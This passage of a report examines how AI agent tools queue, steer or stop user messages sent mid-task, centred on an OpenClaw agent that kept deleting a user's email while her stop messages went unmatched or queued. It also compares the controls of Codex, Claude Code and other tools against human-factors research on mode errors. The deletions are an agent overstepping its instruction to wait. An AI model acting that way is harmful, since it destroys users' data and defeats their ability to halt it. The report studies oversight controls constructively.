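The software still compares the whole message with the list. A later OpenClaw test file requires "do not do that" to stop the agent and "please do not do that" not to, although "please stop" does. In the February code, a comma after the first word ("Stop, don't do anything") prevents a match, because the software removes punctuation only at the end of the message. "Stop deleting my email" isn't on the list. The matching is probably this strict because people also use these words in ordinary requests, and an agent shouldn't abandon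 its work when someone asks it to stop a newsletter.

The list of phrases that stop the agent has kept changing. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, from autumn 2026, gives 20 in English and no longer includes "wait". Someone who learned in February that "wait" stops the agent may now be sending it a steering message instead.

When a message does match, the software ends the turn, discards the waiting messages, stops any subagents and reports how many it stopped. The waiting messages would otherwise start a new turn as soon as the old one ended. Stopping a command that the agent has left running in the background requires a separate order. The test file also covers messages that arrive late. If the stop command was message number 200 in the chat, OpenClaw ignores any message numbered 200 or lower that arrives later.

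### Why the deletions started and why they continued

Yue's post drew close to 10 million views. Readers blamed the lost instruction, the wording of her stop messages, the lack of a remote stop and Yue herself. These explanations are mostly compatible because they concern different moments in the incident.

If the instruction to wait had not been lost, the user would probably not have needed to stop the agent. But the loss explains only why the deletion started. An agent can start doing the wrong thing for many other reasons, such as a misread request or a malicious email, and the user needs to be able to stop it whatever the reason.

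The wording of the stop messages is the best documented of the four, since Yue's messages can be compared with the old list, and none matches. Tom's Hardware reports that commenters told her OpenClaw hard-codes a plain "stop", and the code confirms this. Still, the wording was decisive only in combination with the queue mode. Yue apparently had neither steer mode nor a broader list. Steer mode would have delivered "Do not do that" to the model at the next tool boundary even if the phrase was on no list, and a broader list would have caught it even in collect mode.

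OpenClaw did have a remote stop, since sending "stop" or "/stop" in the same chat should have ended the turn. Yue's statement that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone still accurately describes what happened to her. The chat displayed the agent's commands, but under the default settings it didn't show that her messages were waiting or that a shorter one would have worked. OpenClaw could log the delay, but the logs were on the Mac mini. The 737 crew who couldn't leave the approach mode similarly ended up switching off all the automation.

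Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success with the toy inbox had made her overconfident. That fairly describes her decision to give the agent access to her real inbox with only a chat instruction to restrain it. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, had also said that the tool was unfinished. Her decision was a mistake rather than a slip in Norman's scheme.

The stop messages, by contrast, were close to a pure mode error. Yue's goal was right, she typed what she meant, and her messages would have worked if the queue mode had been interrupt. Treating the whole incident as carelessness leads to the advice to put important rules in MEMORY.md, which is sensible but would not have made her stop messages arrive any sooner. Crawford worried that companies would escape responsibility by blaming the algorithm. In this case it was easy to blame the user for a failure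 that the developers could fix, and partly did fix, by changing a list.

### A new default and more ways to steer

In April OpenClaw began to change how it treated messages that were not stop commands. OpenClaw (2026) added a "Steer" button to waiting messages in its browser control panel, so users could send a message into the current turn without retyping it. Shortly afterwards, OpenClaw (2026) made steer the default in release 2026.4.29. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue* in May, steer is the default because it keeps the agent responsive without starting a second run.

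When steering is the default, a notification from a scheduled job can enter the conversation in the same way as a message from the user, and the agent may drop a long task to deal with it. OpenClaw Optimization describes switching to steering by default around March and keeping scheduled jobs in separate conversations as a precaution. By November, people in a shared chat could by default steer a turn that someone else had started.

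The effect of the "steer" setting also changed during the year, though its name did not. Suppose the model asks for five deletions in one response, the software runs them one after another, and the user's message arrives during the first. Under the January rules, the message cancels the other four. In the documentation from May and the July version of OpenClaw's *Command queue*, the software finishes all five before the model reads the message. By November, the software again skips the remaining four.

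Users can also write "/steer" before a message to send it into the current turn, whatever the queue mode. If the agent can't accept steering at that moment, OpenClaw removes the command and treats the rest as an ordinary prompt. A user trying to redirect the current work may therefore start a new turn after it instead.

The "Send now" link comes closest to what Yue needed at 6:01. It interrupts a running tool so that the model can read a waiting message, but it works only for some tools. For the others, the control panel shows "Steering…" and explains the wait when the user hovers over that label. The OpenClaw documentation describes the link as part of the control panel, so someone writing from an ordinary chat app would not have it.

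### Received, read and acted on

In a chat between people, a typing indicator means that the other person has seen the message and is answering. In OpenClaw, it can appear when a message has only joined the queue. According to the January documentation, the indicator starts immediately "so user experience is unchanged while we wait our turn", and the July version still describes this behavior. In collect mode, someone who had written "Do not do that" could see the indicator and think a reply was coming while the message waited for the deletions to finish. It is unknown whether Yue saw an indicator, and not every chat app supports one.

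The release that repaired the stop phrases also made OpenClaw look more attentive to messages than it was. On Matrix, a chat network, OpenClaw began to send read receipts as soon as a message arrived, before the model had read it. It also began to keep typing indicators visible during long replies. Both changes fix an annoyance, since a silent chat can look broken.

By November OpenClaw was warning users about this difference. An acknowledgement "does not mean the active runtime has consumed" a message, because the software sends the acknowledgement once it has saved the message, even if others are ahead of it in the queue. When OpenClaw runs on Codex, even an entry in the conversation record shows only that the software has stored the message, and the model may not have read it yet. A tool marked "Skipped" doesn't prove that the model has read a user's message either, because reports from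 subagents enter at the same tool boundaries and can cause the agent to skip the same tool calls.

The same goes for a plain-language request to stop. The November documentation warns that such a request does not confirm that the turn has stopped. A recognised stop command does report the outcome, so the user should wait for that report before assuming the agent has halted. Yue was probably not the only user confused by this, since the autumn help page has sections on agents that "will not stop" and on why the bot seems to ignore messages sent in quick succession.

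If Yue sent the same four messages to the November version with its default settings, the model would receive the 6:00 question at the next tool boundary, and "Do not do that" would end the turn at 6:01. If she wrote "Please don't delete those" instead, the message would steer the agent without ending the turn. If the agent were running a command that loops until the inbox is clear, the model would not receive that message until the loop finished.

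## What the Enter key does while an agent is working: Codex and its rivals

OpenAI's Codex comes as a command-line program, which runs in a text-only terminal window, and as a desktop app. Within about a week in February 2026, OpenAI made opposite changes to the two versions: Enter began to redirect the agent in the terminal and to queue messages in the app. OpenClaw made the same change as the terminal version two months later, when it began steering by default.

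### Codex in February 2026

Before version 0.98.0, both Enter and Tab queued a message in the command-line program while the agent was working, although users could turn on redirecting as an experimental feature. On 4 February, Ahmed Ibrahim's code change *Make steer stable by default* made Enter redirect the agent by default and left queueing to Tab. OpenAI released the change the next day in version 0.98.0. GitClear's *Codex* (2026) reproduces the release notes: "Enter sends immediately during running tasks while Tab explicitly queues follow-up input." Users could switch back to the old behavior until version 0.106.0, when, according to GitClear, OpenAI removed the setting.

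The app moved in the opposite direction, from steering to queueing. According to OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026), version 26.205 of the app "added mid-turn steering", so that a message sent during a task would direct the work. Two releases later, version 26.208 "updated follow-up behavior to queue by default." The changelog gives no reason for the reversal. It lists only the month, but the version numbers look like dates, which would put the changes around 5 and 8 February. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it advertised as responding to steering in real time, on the same day that it added steering to the app.

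In the terminal, Enter still redirects the agent and Tab still queues a message, according to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*. The app now has separate Queue and Steer buttons alongside Send. Since an update on 8 November, these buttons have been dimmed when unavailable, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

At first, Tab did nothing when the agent was idle, so a user who pressed it just as the turn ended got no response. *fix(tui): tab submits when no task running in steer mode* made Tab send the message immediately when the agent is idle. This is harmless, since a queued message with nothing ahead of it would start at once anyway. Ctrl+C is riskier because it interrupts a working agent but closes the session when the agent is idle, so a user who tries to stop the agent just after it finishes closes the session by mistake.

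On 2 March OpenAI restored the "Tab to queue" hint (*Commit graph*, 2026). It appears only when the agent is running and the user has typed something, which is when they have to choose between Enter and Tab.

### Sent but not yet accepted

Enter did not always work as the release notes for 0.98.0 described, so even users who knew the rule could get the wrong result. *tui* (Cunningham, 2026), a code change of 3 March, describes a fault in the command-line program that could put a message in the queue meant for Tab when the user pressed Enter while the model was generating. The message then waited until the end of the turn.

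The repair also changed how Codex displays a redirecting message. Codex used to show it in the conversation immediately, as if the agent already had it. Now the message first appears at the bottom of the screen as a "pending steer". Codex shows it in the conversation only after the core, the part of Codex that runs the agent loop, has added it there.

If the user interrupts the turn while messages are waiting, the program puts them all back into the text box, with pending steers ahead of queued messages. The agent receives none of them until the user sends them again. This suits someone who has just seen something go wrong and wants the agent to do nothing for a while.

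Codex may accept a message too late for it to affect what the model does. Cunningham mentions a short interval between the model's last decision and the formal end of the turn. Codex could accept a message during this interval and add it to the conversation. The display now shows such a message as accepted, like any other. Programs that control Codex from outside get even less information. According to OpenClaw's *Codex queue steering and feedback upload*, an acknowledgement from Codex, like one from OpenClaw itself, does not confirm that a steering message has entered the conversation. OpenClaw doesn't automatically resend an unconfirmed message, presumably because the agent might then act on it twice.

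Another timing problem came from how the app delivered steering messages. In a code change recorded in OpenAI's *Commit graph* (2026), Owen Lin explains that the app steered by sending Codex a request to start a turn while one was already running. Normally Codex added the message to the running turn. If that turn had just ended and Codex received the message before the app registered it, Codex started a new turn, and the app could go on treating the message as steering. Lin added a separate steering command that returns an error when no turn is running. The app can also specify which turn the message is for, and Codex rejects the message if a different turn is active. The interface can then show the user that the correction came too late.

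OpenAI was still fixing related faults in November. Version 0.168.0 of the command-line program fixed steering messages that missed a running turn if they arrived while Codex was saving the transcript or just after the user had switched back to a long-running chat. Version 0.169.0 fixed stop requests that arrived late and interrupted the next turn instead of the one the user meant to stop.

After an update on 31 October, the app asked users who reopened it whether to resume an interrupted chat or keep it paused. A version that Releasebot dates to 10 November automatically resumes eligible local chats that were active in the past 24 hours. Someone who quits the app because the agent is doing damage may therefore restart it by reopening the app to see what happened.

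### What users reported

In the OpenAI forum post *A practical Codex app Steer workflow*, a user was surprised that Codex seemed to finish its turn before acting on a Steer message. The user had expected Steer to insert the instruction into the current work. In one test, the user sent "go" five times during a task, and Codex finished what it was doing and then worked through the five messages one by one. The user liked this because they could line up the stages of a job in advance.

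Another user complained of the opposite problem, saying that after a couple of updates Codex steered every message, even though they had chosen queueing in the settings. Someone replied to ask whether they meant the Mac app, the Windows app, the command line or an editor extension.

These posts show that at least two people got something other than what they had asked for. They don't show how often this happens, because users whose messages arrive as expected have little reason to post. The cause is also unclear. The five "go" messages do look queued, since a message that joins the running turn doesn't get its own turn. The app may have been at fault, or the agent may have been writing its closing message, in which case even a working steering function would have had to wait because no tool boundary was left. Cunningham's repair makes a fault more plausible, since it confirms that steering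 messages did end up in the queue in OpenAI's other program.

### How five other products handle the same message

GitHub's developer kit queues a plain message. To interrupt the agent, programmers call a separate function, session.abort(). Wang (2026) notes in the developer tutorial *Day 16* that steering and queueing both create a new user message, while aborting controls the run directly and needs no message.

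Three of the other products redirect the agent by default. *Steer, Don't Queue* announces the change to this default in Amp, a coding agent, and *Queue steering* describes it in the command-line program of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The third is Replit, a service for building software in the browser. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, queues messages in the editor, according to a support reply in *Cursor's queued message doesn't work well with Codex models*. Its command-line program instead drops the current task when the user asks for something else, according to a user's complaint in *Conversation has no steering only interrupt*. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, calls this a known limitation.

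A dash in the table marks a point that these descriptions leave open.

| Product | A plain message during a turn | How to get the other actions | When a redirect takes effect | If the turn ends first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's Copilot SDK | Queues | Redirect: send in "immediate" mode. Interrupt: session.abort() | Before the next call to the model, once any running tool call has finished | The message moves to the front of the queue |
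| Amp | Redirects | Queue: still available in Amp and its command-line program. Interrupt: – | At the next opportunity | – |
| Replit | Redirects | Queue: Cmd+Enter or Ctrl+Enter, or a setting. Interrupt: Stop | During the turn, as the agent continues | – |
| Kiro, command line | Redirects | Queue: Ctrl+S changes the mode. Interrupt: Esc or Ctrl+C | At the next "safe point", without cutting off the current action | The message becomes an ordinary prompt |
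| Cursor, editor | Queues | Send at once: Cmd+Enter or Ctrl+Enter. Interrupt: – | Right away | – |
| Cursor, command line | Starts a new turn and drops the current task | Redirect: none. Queue: exists, but the agent still drops its task | No redirect | – |

Interrupts also differ between products. In Kiro, pressing Esc while a steering message is waiting cancels the current work and immediately sends that message as a new prompt. This is convenient for a user who has typed "Actually, let's do integration tests" and wants the agent to switch now. It is less convenient if the waiting message is "also update the instructions file" and the user presses Esc because the agent is overwriting the wrong folder. The overwriting stops, but the agent immediately starts on the instructions file. In a product that returns waiting messages to the text box, as Codex does, pressing Esc would leave the agent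 idle.

Kiro calls the setting that chooses between steering and queueing "interrupt behaviour", although neither option interrupts anything. Kiro joins several steering messages into one, whereas each queued message starts its own turn. Two contradictory steering messages therefore reach the model in the same message.

Unusually, Replit's agent works through queued messages automatically only while the user has the project editor open on a computer or phone. A user who queues three jobs and closes the editor can't count on finding them done later. The rule limits the damage from a job that goes wrong with nobody around, but it can also delay corrections the user has queued.

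### The same correction in Cursor and Replit

A developer has used the Cursor editor on a Mac for months. In Cursor, Enter queues a message and Cmd+Enter sends it at once, so the developer is used to pressing Cmd+Enter for corrections.

The developer then starts a project in Replit with the default settings and asks the agent to update six software libraries. Each update takes a minute and several tool calls, and the payments library is fifth. After two and a half minutes, the developer remembers that the payments library must stay at its current version, types "Leave the payments library alone" and presses Cmd+Enter.

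| | Enter at 2:30 | Cmd+Enter at 2:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor editor | The agent reads the message at 6:00, after it has updated payments | The agent reads the message right away and can skip payments |
| Replit, default settings | The agent reads the message during the turn and can skip payments | The agent reads the message at 6:00, after it has updated payments |

In Replit, Cmd+Enter sends one message with the opposite of the user's usual behavior. The usual behavior is steering, so Cmd+Enter queues the message. The developer, who is used to steering with Cmd+Enter in Cursor, presses it out of habit and delays the correction by three and a half minutes. This is a mode error in Norman's sense, except that the mode here is determined by which product the developer is using.

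The developer has to remember the product's settings and mode as well as which product is open. If the developer had changed Replit's setting to queueing, Cmd+Enter would steer the agent, as the developer expects. In Replit's Design mode the setting has no effect, and every follow-up message steers. According to OpenAI's *Codex app settings*, the Codex app can also require Cmd+Enter, but only for prompts of more than one line, and the shortcut then just sends the message.

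Replit gives the developer a chance to notice that the message was queued, because a drawer showing it opens above the text box. The drawer's "Steer now" option moves the message into the current turn. The agent starts updating the payments library at 4:00, so the developer has a minute and a half to spot the drawer and understand what it means. If the developer closes the editor right after pressing the keys, the correction may still be in the queue when they come back, long after the agent has updated the library.

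### The argument over defaults

Amp argues that redirecting gets the agent to act on feedback sooner and avoids "unnecessary verification steps". For example, a user might see that a new feature is wrong just as the agent is about to run twenty minutes of tests on it. If the user queues a correction, the agent will first run all the tests on code that the user is going to reject.

Even after the change, Amp's built-in commands for shipping code or getting a review wait for the agent to finish, because people rarely want to ship half-finished work. Users who find the agent changes course too abruptly can begin a message with "When done, then ..." instead of "Now, ...".

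That wording points to an advantage of redirecting that doesn't depend on speed. If redirecting is the default, the agent gets the message during the turn, so the user can ask it in plain language to wait, and a capable model can do so. If queueing is the default, the user can't ask for a redirect in the message itself, because the model won't have read it yet. The user has to know the right key or button.

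But a request to wait works only if the model finishes the first task properly and then remembers the second, possibly an hour later. GitHub also warns that several steering messages in quick succession can make the agent's work worse, and that long ones may confuse it. For a big change of direction, GitHub suggests aborting the turn and starting afresh. Queued messages avoid these problems because each gets its own full turn, in a predictable order. The complaint about Cursor's command-line program shows that users fear the agent will abandon a large task when they add a small request.

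GitHub and Amp disagree less than their defaults suggest. GitHub also recommends steering when the agent is on the wrong path or about to make a mistake. They differ on messages the user hasn't marked as either a correction or additional work, which the software has to treat as one or the other by default. Neither company gives figures to support its choice.

The better default depends on how common corrections are and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a queued correction leaves the user with 30 minutes of repairs and an afterthought delivered too early causes 2 minutes of confusion. If one message in ten is a correction, queueing wastes 30 minutes for every ten messages, and redirecting wastes 18. Queueing wastes less time only when fewer than one message in sixteen is a correction. A company could therefore find that most messages are afterthoughts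 and still be wrong to queue by default.

They also show why a single default is unlikely to suit all agents, since how much it matters that a correction arrives late depends heavily on whether the user can undo what the agent has done. Software could in principle change the default depending on the tool in use. But then what Enter does would depend on yet another hidden condition, so the interface would have to show users what the key will do before they press it.

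### McFarlane's experiment on interrupting people

Researchers faced a similar choice long before there were AI agents, except that they were worried about computers interrupting people. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, distinguishes four ways of doing it. His example is an operator who navigates a drone while eight software agents look for events that could affect its mission and send alerts. Each method has a rough equivalent when the user is the one interrupting:

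| Method | What happens to the drone operator | Equivalent for a working AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Must pause the navigation and deal with the alert | The harness ends the turn at once |
| Negotiated | Learns that there is an alert and decides when, or whether, to deal with it | The model reads the message during the turn and decides what to do about it |
| Mediated | A digital assistant decides when the alert gets through | A separate program reads the message and decides how to deliver it |
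| Scheduled | Gets alerts only at set times, such as every 15 minutes | The message waits until the end of the turn |

The last pair matches least closely, because an operator knows when the 15 minutes will end, but a user rarely knows when a turn will.

To compare the methods, McFarlane had 36 people (18 men and 18 women) play a computer game while a matching task kept interrupting them, according to his dissertation, *Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction* (1998). Because the participants went through repeated trials, he also checked whether practice or carry-over from one condition to the next had affected the results.

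Negotiation was the best method overall, but the immediate method was best for work in which small differences in how promptly people handled the interruption were critical. The experiment clearly supported McFarlane's main hypothesis but gave mixed support to the more specific ones, which he took as a sign that each method involves trade-offs.

McFarlane cites research showing that people's performance drops at first when they resume what they were doing after an immediate interruption. He also gives the example of a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit who were going through their preflight checklist when air traffic control called with new taxi instructions and a warning about wind. They never went back to the checklist, took off with the flaps in the wrong position and crashed.

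The ranking doesn't apply directly to AI agents. The experiment measured how well people played a game and matched items, and a model doesn't have to recover its concentration. Its earlier steps are normally still in the prompt, so it can look up where it was. Agents can still lose a task, though. In Cursor's command-line program, if the user asks for B while the agent is working on A, the agent leaves A unfinished, much as the crew left their checklist, and the user has to notice that A wasn't completed.

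The bigger difference is who is in charge. McFarlane's operator gives the orders, and negotiation protects the operator's attention from the machines. When a user interrupts an agent, negotiation lets the agent decide how to respond. McFarlane borrows from the psychologist Herbert Clark a list of ways people respond to an interruption: comply fully, comply in an altered form, decline, or withdraw. An agent that reads "could you also update the instructions?" during a turn might reasonably put it off until later, but it should not be able to put off "stop".

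The exception in McFarlane's results applies better to agents, because it depends more on the situation than on the person. When an agent is deleting files or sending emails, a delay of a few seconds affects how much can be saved, and McFarlane recommends the immediate method for such cases. Together, the results favor steering for most messages and a separate, immediate control for stopping, rather than a scheduled delay for either.

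With a mediator, such as the model suggested earlier for spotting messages that mean "stop", users might not have to choose. McFarlane calls this approach attractive but controversial, because the user then has to supervise the mediator. If it queued "leave the payments library alone" as an afterthought, the developer would still be waiting for a reply, and the mediator would be another possible cause of the delay.

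## Claude Code: controls whose effect depends on what the agent is doing

Anyone who moves between Cursor and Replit has to remember what each key does in each product. In Claude Code, the same key can also do different things at different moments of the same job. As of late November 2026, Anthropic's documentation describes the rules in enough detail to check where they could confuse users, using a method that researchers first tried on cars and autopilots. Here, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness that runs it.

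### Enter, Ctrl+Enter and Esc

If the user presses Enter while Claude is working, Claude Code queues the message. Despite the name, a queued message often doesn't wait until the job is done. If Claude is running tool calls, Claude Code passes the message on as soon as those calls finish, within the same turn. Most other products call this steering. The message starts a new turn only if the current one ends first.

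In the five-folder example, "Leave photos alone" would therefore arrive in time if Claude deleted the folders one by one. But "Then list what you deleted" would arrive too early, perhaps after the first folder.

The first character of an entry also determines how Claude Code handles it. An entry that begins with "!" is a shell command, which Claude Code runs itself without involving Claude. An entry that begins with "/" is a slash command, which is an instruction to Claude Code. During a turn, Claude Code holds shell commands and most slash commands until the turn ends. A user who sees the deletions getting close to the photos folder might type "! cp -r photos safe" to copy it, but the command would run only after the folder had been deleted. A plain request to spare the folder would have reached Claude at the next tool boundary.

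A few slash commands skip the queue but take effect at different times. The /model command changes the model from the next request in the current turn. The /fast command, which changes the speed, applies from the next turn. The /effort command, which sets how much effort the model puts in, applies from the user's next message, and the user can make it apply sooner by queueing a message while tool calls are running.

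Users who don't want to wait can press Ctrl+Enter to send the queued messages right away, followed by any draft in the input box. The effect on the current turn depends on what Claude is doing. If Claude is running shell commands, subagents or other work that can continue in the background, Claude Code moves that work there, and Claude reads the messages in the same turn. If Claude is only writing a response, or is running something that can't continue in the background, Claude Code interrupts the turn and sends the messages next.

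The rule has exceptions. If a shell command is ahead of the messages in the queue, Ctrl+Enter interrupts the turn whatever Claude is doing. If the draft is itself a shell command, Ctrl+Enter only queues it. Some terminals don't report Ctrl+Enter, so it arrives as plain Enter and queues the draft. Ctrl+X followed by Ctrl+S works in any terminal. The rule is also recent. Anthropic introduced Ctrl+Enter in version 2.1.275, and it always interrupted the turn until version 2.1.281.

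Pressing Esc stops the current response or tool call and keeps the work done so far, according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*. It doesn't send the draft, but if other messages are in the queue, Claude Code sends them right away and Claude starts on those. The agent waits for a new instruction only if the queue is empty. In this respect Claude Code resembles Kiro's command-line program rather than Codex.

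Suppose the user has queued "Then clear out the downloads folder too" and then realises that photos is on the list. They type "Leave photos alone" and press Esc. Claude Code stops the deletion and sends the queued request about downloads, while the correction stays unsent in the input box.

Pressing Esc twice can also open a menu for restoring files or the conversation to an earlier point. For users who turn on editing in the style of the text editor Vim, Esc also switches from inserting text to giving editing commands. Norman found his early mode errors in this same arrangement.

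### A car that sped up on an exit ramp

Asaf Degani, a human-factors researcher, set his cruise control to 40 miles per hour while driving on a highway one rainy night. When the rain stopped, he pressed the gas pedal to speed up to 60. He drove for about ten miles and forgot about the cruise control. At his exit he took his foot off the pedal, expecting the car to slow down for a turn into a usually busy intersection. When its speed fell just below 40, the cruise control took over again and he lost control of the car, but luckily the intersection was empty.

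Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, explain the incident by listing the states of the cruise control and the events that move it between them. In one state, the system is on but has no stored speed. In another, it has a stored speed that the driver is overriding with the pedal. The controls look the same in both, and this car had no indicator to tell them apart. When the driver releases the pedal, the car keeps slowing down in the first state but returns to the stored speed in the second. Even a driver who understands the system perfectly can't tell from the controls which will happen.

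Andre and Degani assume that a person should be able to keep track of the system from its display without relying on memory, which rules out the answer that Degani should have remembered. The standard is strict but fair for anything people use while tired or distracted. Someone who returns to a coding agent after an hour may well have forgotten what they queued.

Their framework is called Ofan, after a Hebrew word for wheels that keep one another turning. It represents the environment, the person's task, the controls, the displays and the machine as five separate modules, in which an event in one can trigger a change in another. Because the displays are separate from the machine, an analyst can check which machine states look alike to the user. If *s* and *t* are two states that can both occur, there is a trap when some key *k* satisfies

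display(*s*) = display(*t*), but result(*s*, *k*) ≠ result(*t*, *k*)

and the difference between the results matters to the user. A designer can remove the trap by making the displays differ or by making the results the same.

### Having a computer search for surprises

Users also act on what they believe about a system, and even a complete display doesn't help someone who misunderstands it, as with the pilots who looked at VNAV ALT and did nothing. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, therefore modeled the user's beliefs as well as the system. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes an autopilot and a pilot's simplified idea of it, each as a set of states and transitions. A program applies the same events to both and looks for any sequence after which they no longer match.

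The technique is called model checking. The program Rushby used, Murφ (pronounced "Murphy"), tries the events in every possible order until it finds a disagreement or runs out of new states. A simulator session with real pilots covers only a small fraction of these sequences.

The test case came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One crew received permission to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain entered that altitude, which armed a function that makes the aircraft level off there. As the aircraft got closer, the autopilot switched by itself to a mode for levelling off smoothly and disarmed the function. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which took the autopilot out of that mode and left nothing to limit the climb. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft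 levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

Rushby's autopilot has just two variables, one for the vertical mode and one for whether the levelling-off function is armed. The pilot's belief has a single variable, which records whether a limit on the climb is in force. According to the belief, the limit ends only when the aircraft arrives or the pilot cancels it. The two machines agree as long as

limit in force (belief) = function armed or levelling off (autopilot)

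Murφ took 0.24 seconds on a 400-megahertz PC to find a sequence that breaks this rule:

| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's belief |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot arms the function | Armed | There is a limit |
| The aircraft gets close to the altitude | Levelling off, function disarmed | There is a limit |
| The pilot adjusts the rate of climb | Climbing, function disarmed | There is a limit |

This had caught the captain by surprise. Leveson and Palmer had already found the problem through a manual search for indirect mode changes, and had proposed a repair that kept the function armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. Rushby made their changes to his model and ran Murφ again. The run showed that setting the aircraft to hold its current altitude now disarmed the function, which the pilot would not expect. After he undid that part of the repair, Murφ showed that the aircraft might level off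 even if the pilot pressed the altitude button a second time to cancel the limit. Rushby made one more change, and Murφ then found no errors in any of the model's seven remaining states.

Products that change their shortcuts every few weeks run the same risk of fixing one surprise and introducing another. Each of Rushby's runs took a quarter of a second or less, so a company could repeat such a check with every release.

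Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that flips the belief to the wrong value. Murφ then found many errors. He added a light that shows whether the function is armed and assumed that the pilot checks it before every action. With these changes, the pilot's actions no longer led to surprises. The assumption is optimistic, because pilots in the cockpit studies often missed changes on their displays.

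The belief included in such a model is hypothetical. Rushby doesn't claim to know what any pilot thinks or that his model matches the real autopilot. He argues that a plausible belief, such as one taken from training material, is enough to find designs that make errors more likely. If the method finds no problem, that shows only that the design matches the belief tested. The method also represents lapses of attention and memory only crudely, if at all, so it can't predict how many people will make mistakes.

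Other work has extended the approach. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) presents the comparison of the two machines to an avionics audience. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines model checking with simulation to find automation surprises early in the design process. *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* (Byrnes and Sturton, 2019) studies mode confusion in drivers. It reports 23 transitions whose outcome the specification did not fully determine, and 52 that violated at least one of the paper's requirements for the information the interface should give the driver.

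Rushby suggests further uses, two of which suit AI agents well. One is to check whether beliefs formed on one aircraft hold for another, which would have caught the Cursor user's trouble with Cmd+Enter in Replit. The other is to turn an instruction manual into a set of states and transitions and compare that set with the system.

### The same test applied to Claude Code

The following table is this report's own analysis of Anthropic's documentation, done by hand and not based on user testing. In each case, the user has typed a plain-text message (the draft) and presses one of the three keys. Any queued messages are also plain text, no dialog is open, and the terminal recognises Ctrl+Enter.

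*Hidden* marks a cell where the same key could have a different result in a situation that may look the same on the screen. *Unexpected* marks a cell where the result contradicts one of three simple beliefs: that Enter makes a message wait until Claude has finished the job, that Ctrl+Enter stops the work and delivers the message, and that Esc stops Claude and leaves it idle. These beliefs are plausible because the first follows from the word "queue", the second was true until version 2.1.281, and the third is true whenever the queue is empty.

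| What Claude is doing | Queue | Enter | Ctrl+Enter | Esc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Empty | Claude reads the draft after the next tool calls or in a new turn (*hidden, unexpected*) | The turn ends and Claude reads the draft | Claude stops and waits |
| Writing | Not empty | The same, with the queued messages first (*hidden, unexpected*) | The turn ends and Claude reads the queued messages, then the draft | Claude stops, then starts on the queued messages (*unexpected*) |
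| Running work that can move to the background | Empty | Claude reads the draft when the tool calls finish (*unexpected*) | The work continues and Claude reads the draft now (*hidden, unexpected*) | The work stops and Claude waits |
| Running work that can move to the background | Not empty | The same, with the queued messages first (*unexpected*) | The work continues and Claude reads the queued messages, then the draft (*hidden, unexpected*) | The work stops and Claude starts on the queued messages (*unexpected*) |
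| Running work that can't move | Empty | Claude reads the draft when the tool calls finish (*unexpected*) | The turn ends and Claude reads the draft (*hidden*) | The work stops and Claude waits |
| Running work that can't move | Not empty | The same, with the queued messages first (*unexpected*) | The turn ends and Claude reads the queued messages, then the draft (*hidden*) | The work stops and Claude starts on the queued messages (*unexpected*) |

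We inferred some of the table's entries. Anthropic explains what happens to a message queued during tool calls, but not to one queued while Claude is writing a response that then leads to tool calls. We assume Claude Code treats that message like any other queued message. Anthropic also doesn't say what Ctrl+Enter does with a draft when nothing is queued, and we assume it sends the draft immediately.

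Thirteen of the 18 cells have at least one mark. That number depends on the chosen beliefs, and some marks matter much more than others.

Most of the surprises with Enter are mild, and they are welcome when the message is a correction. While Claude is writing, nobody can predict when the message will arrive, because the model hasn't yet written the part of the response that would contain any tool call.

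According to Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), prompts from plugins wait until the end of the turn unless the programmer chooses to have them delivered at the next step. Anthropic's description of queueing includes no such option for messages that a person types, so a user who wants Claude to finish first has to say so in the message.

It is hard to know whether Ctrl+Enter can move the running work to the background, and Anthropic's documentation describes no label that shows this. Someone who knows the rule and sees a shell command running can guess that it will move, but a setting that turns off other background features presumably turns off this one too. The range of work that runs in the background is also changing. On 6 November, Anthropic (2026) added a group of long-running calls to outside services, which Claude Code sends to the background as soon as they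 start.

Every cell in the Ctrl+Enter column would be ambiguous without the assumption that the terminal reports the key, because the screen looks the same whether or not it does.

The differences are largest when one shell command deletes all five folders. With the timings used earlier, it runs from second 5 to second 105. The user types "Stop, I need what's left" and presses a key at second 40, with nothing in the queue:

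| Key | What happens | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Enter | Claude reads the message at 105 | Nothing |
| Ctrl+Enter | The deletion continues in the background while Claude reads the message | Drafts, photos and exports, if Claude stops the deletion by 45 |
| Ctrl+Enter in a terminal that doesn't report it | Claude reads the message at 105 | Nothing |
| Esc | The deletion stops at 40 | What is left of logs, and the other three |

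Claude can end background work with a tool called TaskStop, and the example allows five seconds for choosing a step. However, the deletion ends only if the model interprets the message correctly and acts on it. If the user presses Esc after Ctrl+Enter, the deletion may keep running, because it is no longer part of the response or tool call that Esc stops. The user can stop it from the list opened by the /tasks command. Stopping background subagents takes a separate key combination.

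Even when Ctrl+Enter interrupts the turn, the current action may keep running. On 6 November, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handles tool calls "that finish after a new message interrupts the turn", so some calls evidently continue after the interruption.

None of the Esc cells is *hidden*, because Claude Code lists the queued messages on the screen. Users are surprised because they believe Esc leaves Claude idle. Pressing Esc with a message in the queue could also trigger a bug, which was fixed in version 2.1.335, recorded by Releasebot on 3 December. The rewind menu could leave out the entry for a skill (a packaged set of instructions) that the user had just stopped, and count the skill's edits under the previous prompt. A user trying to undo those edits might have looked in the wrong place.

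### What the design gets right

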